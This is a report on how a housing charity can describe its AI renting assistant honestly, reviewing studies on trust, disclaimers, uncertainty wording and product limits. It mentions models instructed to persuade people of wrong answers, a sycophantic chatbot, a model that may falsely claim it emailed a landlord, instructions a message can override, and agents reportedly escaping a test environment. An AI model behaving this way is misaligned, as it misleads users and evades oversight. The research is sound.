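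In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn from an AI model's bad track record. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with a model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In one experiment, it was either right in all of the first four conversations or wrong in all of them. In the fifth, it argued against an answer that the participant had got right and was very sure of.

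Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. Among these, the model with a good record persuaded 67% to abandon a correct answer, compared with 21% for the model with a bad record. Among participants who didn't see the correct answers, the figures were 38% for the good record and 48% for the bad one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Trust in the model tended to start high, and it fell only when participants saw evidence of mistakes.

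A model told to win an argument is probably more persuasive than one that has made an ordinary mistake. The participants in this experiment were also psychology students, and a tenant at risk of losing their home has more reason to be careful. But tenants use the assistant because they don't know the answer, and they may not learn the correct one until a judge tells them, if at all. The charity could supply some of the missing feedback by publishing the wrong answers its advisers find, next to the right ones.

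The WildChat conversations also suggest that people correct a belief more easily when the failure is obvious. O'Brien and colleagues used internet addresses as a rough stand-in for users. Of the addresses that sent a request assuming web access, 18% did so in more than one conversation, while none of the 62 that asked for a picture or other media did. A missing picture is hard to overlook, but a user may never notice that a summary of a web page is invented. (Some users whose requests failed obviously may simply have stopped using the chatbot, which would produce the same pattern.)

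People can keep overestimating a system even after using it regularly. In 2022 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety surveyed regular users of three driver-assistance systems, none of which can drive a car without supervision. It found that 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPilot Assist users were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving. These figures show that the belief can survive a lot of use, though not that use strengthens it, since people who like the idea of a self-driving car may be more likely to buy certain models. On most journeys, nothing happens to contradict the belief. Similarly, a tenant who has had ten good answers about deposits from an AI model may have seen no reason to doubt what it says about an eviction notice.

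### False conclusions the charity can foresee

None of these studies tested a housing charity's page on tenants. Still, they make several false conclusions from "Our assistant answers your questions about renting" easy to foresee:

| A tenant may conclude that the assistant | In fact |
|---|---|
| is as reliable about eviction as about deposits | In the charity's test of 600 questions, 10% of the eviction answers were wrong, and about 1% of the others |
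| knows the rules for the tenant's own home | Nobody has checked its answers about Scotland |
| will read a page on the council's website | It looks only at the charity's advice pages |
| will remind them about a hearing | Its calendar only counts days |
| will admit it when it doesn't know | It may give a wrong answer just as fluently as a right one |

All of these could affect what a tenant does. The charity already knows the facts in the right-hand column or can find them out in an afternoon, so it can't excuse the draft by saying that nobody knows everything the model can do.

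The sceptic's second premise is fairly strong as a claim that readers infer abilities the page doesn't mention, but it also requires them to take the page as a complete list, and the evidence for that is much weaker. WildChat users asked a text-only chatbot to sing, to play calm songs and to improve the quality of a video. People seem to try things on a chatbot even when nobody has advertised them. A housing charity's page may suggest a narrower product than an empty chat window does, and some tenants may never think of asking the assistant to translate a letter. They would miss a useful feature, but that wouldn't lead them to miss a deadline unless the charity had written that the assistant "only" answers questions about renting.

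The charity could test the draft on tenants rather than rely on experiments with students and programmers. It could show the draft to 20 tenants who have never used the assistant and ask what they think the assistant would do with a hearing date, a link to the council's website and a question about a flat in Glasgow. If five of them expect a reminder about the hearing, the charity will have to correct that belief before publishing the page.

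## Whether people understand disclosures and disclaimers

If a quarter of tenants expect the assistant to remind them about a hearing, the charity will probably think of adding a warning. Most chatbots already carry one, and a line of small print is easy to add. Whether it helps depends on which effect researchers measure, and they often measure one effect and draw conclusions about another.

Suppose the charity puts the line "Ring us before you act on an answer about eviction" above the chat box. A tenant has to notice the line and understand it, which includes realising that a letter headed "notice seeking possession" is about eviction. The line may then lower their trust in the assistant. It may also change when they rely on the assistant, ideally so that they doubt its wrong answers and still use its right ones. Finally, it may improve what they do about the letter. A tenant can get through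 some of these stages and fail at the next. For example, they might understand the warning but read it at two in the morning, when nobody is answering the phone, and act on the answer anyway.

### Noticing and understanding

In *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise*, Irfan (2026) argues that people stop noticing labels that appear everywhere, and compares them to cookie banners. Irfan adds that YouTube often puts its label for altered videos in an expanded description that many viewers never open. The article is an opinion piece about synthetic media, but a tenant who has seen "AI can make mistakes" under every chatbot has probably stopped reading it too.

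People can notice a label and still misunderstand it. Advertisers use a small symbol called AdChoices to show that they chose an advert based on the websites someone had visited. In one study, nearly half of participants thought clicking the symbol would take them to a site where they could buy adverts, according to Cardozo AELJ's *Lorrie Cranor* (2014), an account of a talk by a leading privacy researcher.

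### Lower trust, but no more confidence about when to rely

The most detailed recent experiment on trust concerns health questions. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 500 American adults to five groups. One group, of 116 people, saw only the words "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a simulated chatbot. The other 384 people first worked through one of four sets of cards. Each set described risks of language models, with an example conversation for each risk and an explanation of what was wrong with the conversation. Two sets covered general risks and two covered risks specific to health. One set of each kind began with cards on how models work, explaining for instance that they generate text by probability. Everyone then saw the same five scripted conversations, on subjects such as arthritis and loneliness.

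On a scale from 1 to 5, trust averaged 2.73 among people who had seen cards and 3.13 among those who hadn't. The researchers report this as d = −0.45. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people within each group differ from one another. The standard deviation here was about 0.9, so

d ≈ (2.73 − 3.13)/0.9 ≈ −0.44,

which matches the published figure apart from rounding. Dividing in this way makes it possible to compare studies that use different scales. If trust follows a bell curve in both groups, a random person who saw the cards would trust the models less than a random person who didn't about 62% of the time. With no effect, it would be 50%.

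The health-specific cards lowered trust more than the general ones (d = −0.26). Explaining how models work may have lowered it a little further, but that result was not statistically significant.

None of the cards made people more confident about deciding when to use AI for health questions. Confidence averaged 3.85 with cards and 3.97 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many participants wrote that they would verify important information, but few said what they would check or how. Some drew the wrong lesson, including one who took an example about privacy to mean that an AI could pull up a real person's medical records.

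The effects also depended on what people already knew about AI, which Zhou and colleagues measured with two quiz questions. In the group without cards, the people who knew least were the most trusting and the most confident. The cards lowered trust most among people who knew least, bringing it closer to that of better-informed people. Confidence rose only among people who already knew more. The researchers tested at least ten such interactions, so one or two could be due to chance. However, the link between knowledge and confidence (p = 0.001) would remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

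This experiment didn't measure reliance, because participants never had to accept or reject an answer. People can also feel confident about when to rely on AI without being good at judging it. If the least-informed people began with too much confidence, losing some of it may have helped them.

The experiment can't show whether "AI can make mistakes" works, because every group got some warning. The people with cards also spent time rating how important each risk was, so a tenant who only glances at a notice will probably react less.

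### Short warnings

In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) asked 186 medical students to choose between two diagnoses for each of three ambiguous patients. The students then saw advice, attributed to ChatGPT, explaining why the other diagnosis was correct. Students who also saw a prominent warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for students who saw no warning.

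The title is somewhat too strong. Based on the confidence interval, the warning could have halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them. The students also took so little of the advice that there was little for a warning to prevent. A tenant who knows no housing law may rely on such advice much more.

In a much larger experiment on warnings about flattery, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a dispute from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Participants saw either no banner above the chat or one of three banners. The first said that the chatbot was AI. The second added that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third also said that this had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

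Telling people that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. The two stronger banners slightly lowered trust and made the chatbot seem less objective (d between −0.11 and −0.18). But people who saw these banners were about as sure as everyone else that they had been in the right, and about as willing to apologise or make amends.

Before the experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues set a rule for concluding that a banner made no meaningful difference to these outcomes. Only one of the four comparisons involving the stronger banners met that rule, and the other three were inconclusive. A safer conclusion is that the warnings changed people's opinion of the chatbot more clearly than they changed its influence. If so, the line "We are on the tenant's side" might make a tenant with a weak case think less of the charity's assistant but leave them just as sure of winning.

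Some readers may even see a disclaimer as a reason for trust. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, collected 378 ratings from 52 people who read short passages about finance, medicine and AI. In written comments, some said a disclaimer made the AI seem honest or aware of its limits. One said this increased their confidence in the information.

The numbers in this small, exploratory survey don't show that disclaimers raise trust, and where the disclaimer appeared made no significant difference. Participants also rated how much "the disclaimer" had influenced them, but the question can't have measured influence very well, because passages with no disclaimer averaged 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.26 for those with a banner at the top. The comments are still plausible. If a charity publishes its eviction results, readers are right to notice its honesty, and they go wrong only if they conclude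 that its eviction answers are therefore reliable.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, June 2026) reviews 18 studies relevant to chatbots that organisations use to give advice. It distinguishes between doubting an answer, trying to check it, succeeding in checking it, and relying on it. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, but few measured doubt or checking directly. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Telling people where a system tends to fail looked more promising, but there was little evidence on it. Few of the studies involved an organisation's own chatbot in real use.

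The reviewers also note that advertising can cancel out a warning, as "Expert housing advice" might on the charity's page. A disclaimer also may not protect the organisation. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading information, although the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The decision didn't depend on a warning about mistakes, so it is only indirect evidence about disclaimers, but it suggests that an accurate advice page won't excuse a wrong answer in the chat.

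### Relying on the right answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) found in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* that a disclaimer did help on one task. They asked 400 people to answer two logic questions from a law school admission test and to estimate how many beans or chickpeas were in each of two photographed jars. Participants answered, saw advice from GPT-4o that was randomly chosen to be good or bad, and answered again. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it and adapt it to their own problem.

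On the logic questions, when the advice differed from their first answer, people who saw the reminder followed 71% of the good advice and 44% of the bad. Without it, they followed 66% of the good and 56% of the bad. The study's measure of reliance is the share of good advice people followed divided by the share of bad advice they followed. The reminder raised this ratio from about 1.2 to 1.6 on the logic questions but made no reliable difference to it for the jars. Even on the logic questions, people's final answers were not significantly more accurate with the reminder.

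Bo and colleagues also tried highlighting the uncertain words in the model's advice. On the logic questions, people with the highlighting rejected more of the bad advice (62%) but seemed to follow less of the good advice (52%).

This trade-off matters a great deal when an assistant is usually right. Suppose tenants would follow 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones without a warning, but 60% and 30% with a stern one. The warning means they follow right answers at twice the rate of wrong ones, up from 1.5 times. But if 98% of answers are right, then for every 1,000 answers it stops tenants from following 6 wrong ones and 294 right ones. For answers about eviction, 90% of which were right in the charity's test, it stops them from following 30 wrong ones and 270 right ones.

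That may be a good trade-off if the tenants ring the charity instead, but a terrible one if they do nothing. This is a reason to put the warning on answers about eviction, with a phone number, rather than on everything the assistant writes.

Training doesn't seem to fully protect people from bad AI advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions containing deliberate errors reasoned significantly worse than those who received suggestions without errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show how much the course helped, but it gives reason to doubt that a one-sentence disclaimer would be enough protection.

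### Cues inside the answers

The charity can also change the answers themselves. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants saw answers from Theta, a fictional model that was right half the time. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

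| What came with the answer | Participants agreed when it was right | Participants agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links to sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

(Agreement with wrong answers was so high partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made people more likely to agree with an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Links made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones, although people opened a link only about a quarter of the time. Links also made people more confident when the answer was wrong. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and participants relied less on those.

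In a trial with 111 medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found that misleading explanations reduced accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

The charity could therefore have the assistant link each answer to the relevant passage in its advice pages. Kim and colleagues used real, relevant links, but a link to an outdated page about "no fault" notices could make a wrong answer more convincing.

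### The drug facts box

The best evidence that a disclosure can improve decisions comes from medicine. The American physicians Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin designed the drug facts box, a one-page table that gives numbers for a drug's benefits and harms. According to *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, which Woloshin co-wrote, the box for the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab states that the two main trials taken together showed no meaningful benefit over a placebo.

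Schwartz and Woloshin published two randomised trials of the facts box in 2009. The Doctor Will See You Now reports that 231 adults received printed adverts for two heartburn drugs, and 219 received adverts for two cardiovascular drugs. Some of the adverts contained the usual brief summary and others contained a facts box. Participants were aged 35 to 70 and posted back their answers.

The box improved both understanding and hypothetical choices. Dartmouth Medicine reports that in the heartburn trial, 70% of people with the box recognised that one drug was much more effective than the other, compared with 8% of those without it. When asked which drug they would take, 68% with the box chose the better one, compared with 31% without it. In the other trial, 72% with the box correctly identified how much a statin reduced the risk of a heart attack, compared with 9% without it. Of those without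 the box, 65% overestimated the benefit at least tenfold.

The comparison groups never received the numbers on benefit, so these trials don't show how much the table itself contributed. In *Risk communication in tables versus text*, Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020) tested this by giving 2,305 British adults the same facts about either antibiotics for ear infections or flu vaccination, in a table or in prose. People given the table did better on 12 comprehension questions while they could still see the information (d = 0.39), but six weeks later they remembered it only slightly better (d = 0.12). The format made no difference to trust, to how informed people felt or to which treatment they would recommend.

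Therefore, much of the large effect in the earlier trials probably came from providing the numbers at all. For the charity, publishing the eviction result matters more than the layout, though a table should help.

### Privacy labels

Website privacy policies are a less encouraging precedent. In *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats*, McDonald, Reeder and colleagues found that most policies require a college reading level. They also tested 749 internet users, who couldn't reliably understand companies' practices from ordinary policies, policies with a short summary on top, or a standardised format.

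Cranor and Patrick Kelley then helped design a privacy label modelled on nutrition labels, with a fixed table showing what data a company collects and how it uses that data. In a laboratory study by Kelley and colleagues, 24 participants found information faster and more accurately with the label than in ordinary policies. A larger online study, with 789 participants according to IGERT's *Standardized format for privacy policies*, compared the label and two short variants with full and layered policies. The standardised formats again improved speed and accuracy. The studies tested how well people could find and understand information, but didn't establish that people would then choose companies that collect less.

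Apple introduced privacy labels in its App Store in December 2020, and Google followed in 2022. In both stores, developers fill in the labels themselves. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig et al., 2022) examined 1,759 iPhone apps. Of those labelled as collecting no data, about 80% contained tracking software, and about two thirds contacted a known tracking company as soon as they started. In 2023, the Mozilla Foundation compared the labels of 40 popular Android apps with the apps' privacy policies and found discrepancies in nearly 80%.

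Putting a false statement in a clear label is worse than leaving it in a policy that few people read, because the label makes it easier to understand. The same is true of putting outdated error rates in a clear table.

### The case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think results like these are typical. In "The Failure of Mandated Disclosure" (2011) and the book *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they argue that mandated disclosure rarely works, and that lawmakers require it because it looks helpful and costs the state little. A disclosure works only if lawmakers choose the right facts, companies present them properly, and people read, understand and use them.

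Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that people don't want to make many of the decisions that disclosures are meant to prepare them for, and usually want advice more than data. A single disclosure is often too long, and even short ones accumulate until nobody could read them all. In their view, simplifying doesn't solve this, because a complicated choice stays complicated and the details that are cut may be the ones a reader needed.

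The drug facts box is good evidence against the claim that ordinary people can't use data, but its conditions are favourable. The patient already has a decision to make, only a few outcomes matter, researchers have counted them, and every box has the same layout. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil similarly argue in *Full Disclosure* (2007) that disclosure works best when it fits into the way people already make a choice. The trials don't address the worry about accumulating disclosures, because people who have agreed to take part in a study will read the box.

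A general-purpose model has almost none of these advantages. Zhou and colleagues point out that the usual risk communication techniques assume a limited set of actions with countable outcomes, whereas people can ask a language model anything. People interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of labels for AI models, doubted that a label could cover such complexity, and some wanted it to describe quality in relation to a particular area of use.

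Short descriptions do better when the use is fixed. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) asked 235 people to write an email for or against a proposed AI system, using either a full report on its risks and benefits or a short card. Developers, compliance experts and members of the public all wrote better emails in less time with the card. But each card described only one use of one system.

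Ben-Shahar and Schneider seem to be right about the bare model that the charity rents, because no box could list what it is for. But the charity's product is closer to a drug with an approved use. A tenant has to decide whether to act on an answer or speak to an adviser, and the charity has measured some of what matters to that decision. A two-row table could show the product's error rates for eviction and for everything else. The table would leave out Scottish tenancies and houseboats, just as a drug's box leaves out untested uses, so it needs another line to tell tenants that the charity hasn't checked everything.

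Ben-Shahar and Schneider prefer advice, which also suits the charity because it employs advisers. Telling tenants to ring the charity about eviction may be more useful than giving them any error rate, provided the page also includes instructions for when the line is closed.

### A comprehension test for the charity's page

The charity could turn its questions about the draft into a proper test by describing situations to tenants and asking what they would do. This is better than asking whether the page is clear, because people can find a page clear and still misunderstand it. Participants should be able to look back at the page, as they could in real life.

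| Situation | Answer that shows understanding | Harmful mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant gives you a date by which you must leave. What do you do? | Check it with an adviser | Act on it without checking |
| You told the assistant about a hearing on the 14th. What will it do on the 13th? | Nothing | Remind me |
| Your flat is in Glasgow. How good is its answer? | Nobody has checked | As good as for England |
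| It answers a simple deposit question and links to the charity's page. What do you do? | Open the link, then use the answer | Ignore it, because AI is always wrong |
| You live on a houseboat, which the page doesn't mention. How good is its answer? | The page doesn't say | Reliable, or the page would have warned me |

The deposit question tests whether the warning has frightened people away from good answers. The houseboat question tests for what Irfan calls false reassurance, when people assume that anything without a label is safe. Irfan wants regulators to measure false reassurance as well as the share of people who can correctly explain what a label means.

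Under the European Commission's guideline for the leaflets in medicine packets, at least 16 of 20 people should be able to find and understand each important point. The charity could start in the same way with 20 tenants, rewrite whatever they misread and test the new version with 20 others. A test of this size is useful for finding problems, because a mistake that 10% of tenants make will appear at least once in a group of 20 about 88% of the time. But it is too small to show reliably that the wording works. If 16 of 20 tenants understand a point, the true share could be anywhere from 58% to 92%.

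To test the final version, the charity could recruit 200 tenants and randomly show half of them the new page and half the old draft. It should recruit them from callers to its phone line and visitors to advice centres rather than from its supporters, and include people who read little English, people reading on phones and people who have recently received an eviction notice. If any of these groups is especially important, the charity should recruit enough people from it to analyse their results separately.

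A reasonable pass mark would be for at least 80 of the 100 people who see the new page to show understanding on each question, and for no more than 4 to make the harmful mistake. If 4 people make it, the upper end of the confidence interval is just under 10%. As a rough comparison, a US federal appeals court said in a 1973 case about Firestone tyres that it would be hard to overturn a finding of deception if an advert had misled 10% or 15% of buyers.

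The page would count as misleading if more tenants than that finished reading it with a false belief that could affect what they do about their housing. The group that read the old draft shows whether the new wording helped. If 30% of each group expect a reminder, the belief probably comes from other chatbots, and a lawyer defending the charity would argue that the page didn't cause it. The charity should still treat the page as a failure, because tenants who expect a reminder could miss their hearings.

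Passing this test shows only that tenants understand the page. To measure reliance, the charity could show them a mix of right and wrong answers from the assistant and record which they would act on and which they would check. Afterwards, it would have to tell them which answers were wrong. It should also repeat the test with people who have used the assistant for several months, since they may have stopped noticing the line about eviction.

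## Stating what is not known in plain words

The charity needs to write a good page before it can usefully test whether tenants understand it. It has to explain what it doesn't know in words a worried person can follow, without scaring tenants away from answers that are mostly right.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

A tenant asks when they have to leave their flat, and the assistant gives a date. At that moment the tenant and the charity could be unsure about four different things:

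| What is uncertain | In this case | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Whether this answer is right | The date may be wrong | Checking the date with an adviser |
| What the error rate is | 6 of 60 eviction answers were wrong, so the true rate could be about 5% to 20% | Marking more answers |
| What happens on untested tasks | The flat may be in Glasgow | Testing those tasks or blocking them |
| What an update will change | The provider may replace the model next month | Keeping a fixed version and testing the next one before switching |

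Resolving one of these uncertainties can leave the others unresolved. If the advisers marked a million eviction answers and found exactly 10% were wrong, the tenant still wouldn't know whether their own answer was one of them, and the result wouldn't help anyone in Glasgow.

The warning "AI can make mistakes" tells the tenant only that this answer might be wrong. That is true of a product that is wrong once in a million answers and of one that is wrong half the time. The tenant would see the same words with either product, so the warning is no evidence of which one they are using (its likelihood ratio is 1). They can't tell from it whether to ring an adviser about every answer or about none.

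### What people take "very likely" to mean

Adding a word such as "rarely" or "often" would at least distinguish a good product from a bad one if readers agreed on its meaning. The best-known research on how readers interpret such words concerns the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which gives its probability words fixed meanings. In its 2007 report, "very likely" meant a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" a probability below 10%.

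Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, showed 223 people 13 sentences based on a report by the panel and asked what probability each sentence was meant to convey. One group saw only the sentences. Another could also click a button at any time to look up the official meanings of the probability words. Two more groups saw a numerical range next to each of those words.

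When the sentences contained no numbers, a quarter of people took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The median estimate for "very unlikely" was 33%, the same as for "unlikely". Letting people look up the meanings helped only slightly. Putting the numbers in the sentences reduced the share of estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%.

Even with a range below 10% printed beside "very unlikely", the median estimate was still 17%. Some of this misreading may be due to the sentences rather than the probability words. The researchers had reversed some of the IPCC's sentences to get enough examples of "unlikely", and in one of the reversed sentences, heatwaves were "very unlikely" to "not continue to become more frequent".

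A later study collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people took the IPCC's probability words to mean something closer to 50% than the IPCC intended (Budescu, 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). Most took "very likely" to mean around 70%, according to an account from Fordham University. Budescu recommends always giving a numerical range with the word. The charity should therefore expect tenants to disagree about what "usually right" means, and a glossary on another page won't help much.

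Two phrases can also suggest similar probabilities but make readers think of different outcomes. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, reports eight experiments. In one, 481 people in the UK read that an event was "unlikely" or that there was "a small possibility" of it. Their average estimates of the probability were 24% for "unlikely" and 19% for "a small possibility". But when they had to choose a reason to complete the sentence, 97% of those who read "unlikely" chose a reason why the event would not happen, compared with 20% of those who read "a small possibility". If this also applies to housing advice, "This answer is unlikely to be wrong" will make tenants think of reasons to trust it, while "There is a small chance that this answer is wrong" is more likely to make them check.

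The assistant will also use words like "likely" and "unlikely". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models assign higher probabilities to such words than people do. If the assistant writes that a tenant is "likely" to get their deposit back, the tenant may take the word to mean a different probability than the model would. The charity could instruct the assistant to explain what the outcome depends on instead.

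### Ranges and trust

Organisations often leave out uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will make people trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested whether it does in four online experiments with 4,249 people (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). In the first, participants read a short text about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global temperatures. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", or a sentence explaining that there was some uncertainty and the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

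Across the four experiments, giving a range reduced trust in the number slightly (d = −0.15), while the vague sentence reduced it much more (d = −0.55). The range made almost no difference to trust in the people responsible for the number (d = −0.03). In a later test, 1,531 readers saw a live BBC News article. Those who saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% with the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" thought the figure less certain than those who saw no range, but didn't trust it measurably less. Adding only the word "estimated" had no clear effect on how certain the figure seemed.

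A follow-up, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, also found that a vague admission of uncertainty reduced trust in the information more than a range did. It suggests avoiding phrases such as "there is some uncertainty around this figure", and "AI can make mistakes" is similarly vague. These studies used official statistics, but they give the charity some reason to think that it would lose more trust by giving a vague disclaimer than by giving its actual results.

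But preserving trust isn't the charity's main aim. If a tenth of its eviction answers are wrong, tenants ought to trust them less. The second experiment is more awkward for the charity, because halving or doubling the width of the range made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. They may have had no way to tell whether a range was wide. Tenants who read "5 to 20 in every 100" may have the same difficulty, so the charity also needs to tell them what to do about the uncertainty.

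### Counts instead of percentages

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer recommends natural frequencies, which are counts of cases within a group. They help most when people have to combine several probabilities. Suppose the charity's software puts a "check this" flag on 75% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Of the 600 answers in the charity's test, 12 were wrong. The software would flag 9 of those and about 59 of the 588 right answers, so only 9 of the 68 flagged answers, or about 13%, would be wrong. Without these counts, a tenant who sees the flag might conclude that the answer is probably wrong.

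Doctors have the same problem with screening tests. Gigerenzer's *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* (2015) reports that only 21% of 160 gynaecologists could use the usual probabilities to work out how likely a woman with a positive mammogram was to have breast cancer. After learning to turn the probabilities into counts, 87% could.

Counts help less when people haven't had the training. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a meta-analysis in which 24% of people solved such problems with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities. In their own study, many participants turned the counts back into probabilities and got stuck. The charity should therefore do the calculation itself and tell tenants that about 13 in every 100 flagged answers are wrong.

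A simple error rate needs no calculation, and these studies don't show that "10 in every 100 answers" is easier to understand than "10%". But the longer wording makes clear that the number is a share of answers, whereas someone could read "10% wrong" to mean that a tenth of every answer is wrong. The charity should use the same total throughout, because a hurried reader who saw "6 of 60" for eviction and "6 of 540" for everything else might notice only the sixes and think the two rates were the same.

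### Confidence labels on individual answers

Tenants care most about whether the answer they get is right, and a label on each answer would address that uncertainty. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested such labels on 5,151 American adults who used AI. Each participant saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer, right or wrong, about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some screenshots indicated high or low confidence with a word, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a remark about the sources.

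Participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 on average and low-confidence answers at 3.62. That difference is very small for labels meant to separate answers that are probably right from those that are probably wrong. The participants hadn't asked the questions themselves and had nothing at stake, so a tenant might pay more attention.

The researchers also interviewed eight AI users, who disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right or came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so they didn't need to. The charity would have to explain the percentage and have evidence that it was accurate.

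More detailed uncertainty labels may not help. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with an AI's answers more often without making them better at spotting errors. Marking uncertain relations within the answer led people to click fewer links and search the web less.

Blanchard and colleagues found targeted warnings more promising than general ones. They cite a study in which descriptions of an AI's typical failures helped people notice its errors and rely on it more appropriately in three areas. The charity can use its separate result for eviction to write a description like this.

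### What the plain language standard asks for

ISO's *Plain language* (ISO 24495-1, 2023) defines plain language as communication so clear that its intended readers can easily find what they need, understand it and use it. It contains no requirements, only guidelines on what authors "should" do, and the International Plain Language Federation's *ISO plain language standard* explains that the standard is for guidance, not certification. The Federation counted roughly 485 ideas in it, only 7% of them about word choice.

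Some of the others concern honesty. Authors should include nothing false or misleading, and should not hide or omit anything readers need to know. By this standard, a short, friendly sentence isn't plain if it omits the fact a tenant most needs. Authors should also cut what readers don't need, which is the best argument against listing everything the model can do.

ISO also wants writers to consider readers' available time and emotional state, use a language they know, and test the document with them. It distinguishes plain language from "easy language", which is for people who have difficulty reading, for example because they aren't fluent. The charity may need an easy-language version as well as translations.

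### Describing what the charity has decided

The charity has so far been trying to describe what the assistant can do. Another proposal is to instead describe the product's purpose, what it is connected to, what it is allowed to do, and how people have tested it.

The charity can know all of these. Its staff decided what the assistant was for, connected the advice pages and the calendar, and marked the answers. In this respect the product is like the kettle, which its makers specified before they built it. The charity can see from the list of tools that the assistant can't send reminders, even without knowing the model's full range of abilities.

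The description also needs the test results, because a purpose is no evidence that the product works.

EU law already treats medical devices roughly this way. A device's "intended purpose" is the use that the manufacturer gives in its labels, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation. The manufacturer needs evidence that the device is safe and works for that purpose. It may not suggest other uses in its advertising, but it doesn't have to list unrelated things the device could be used for.

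Engineers call the conditions in which an automated vehicle is designed to drive its "operational design domain". These can include the type of road, the speed, the weather and the time of day. When Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022, the system could drive only on certain motorways and at up to 60 km/h. The car could compare its speed and position with these limits and ask the driver to take over.

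The charity could describe its operating conditions as common questions about renting in England, typed in English. But the chatbot can't directly measure whether a conversation meets those conditions. The model has to work out from the tenant's message whether the flat is in Scotland, and the tenant may not mention it. The charity could solve part of this problem by asking for a postcode before the chat starts and having ordinary software turn away anyone with a Scottish one.

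### Why a missing permission is a firmer limit than an instruction

If the charity doesn't want the assistant to email landlords, it could write "Never email a landlord" in the system prompt or leave out the email tool.

A language model produces text, so a chatbot can send an email only if the model writes a request in an agreed format and other software reads it and sends the message. An instruction not to send emails is also text, which the model processes along with whatever the tenant types or pastes in. The model will usually follow the instruction, but an unusual message may lead it to write the request anyway, and the software will send the email. If there is no email tool, the request has no effect, however the tenant words the message.

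The same applies to data access. An instruction not to discuss other tenants' cases may fail, but the assistant can't reveal case files that the product can't access.

Without an email tool, the model can still write "I've emailed your landlord", so the description still needs to make clear that the assistant can't send email. Permissions limit only what the product can do and see, so they won't prevent it from giving a tenant the wrong deadline.

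Even these limits depend on software that can have faults, as OpenAI found when its agents escaped from a test environment. A broad permission can also make a narrow one pointless. For example, a tool that opens any web address could send a tenant's words to a stranger as part of the address. But an assistant that can only look up advice pages and count days has few ways to cause this kind of harm, and one person could check its permissions in an afternoon.

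### Abilities that a purpose leaves out

A description such as "helps tenants in England with common questions about renting" might hide abilities that readers would want to know about. They wouldn't learn from it that the assistant can work out where a photograph was taken, or translate a letter that a tenant can't read.

The objection is right about descriptions that contain only a purpose. The charity should add any ability it knows about that would affect what a reasonable reader does. It could test translation and make that part of the purpose. For abilities it doesn't know about, it can say only that there may be some.

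EU rules on medical devices deal with a similar problem by requiring manufacturers to consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose. The charity will be able to see from its log how people use its assistant. If a fifth of them ask about benefits, the charity can't excuse untested answers by saying the assistant was meant only for questions about renting. It should either test the assistant's answers about benefits or try to block them.

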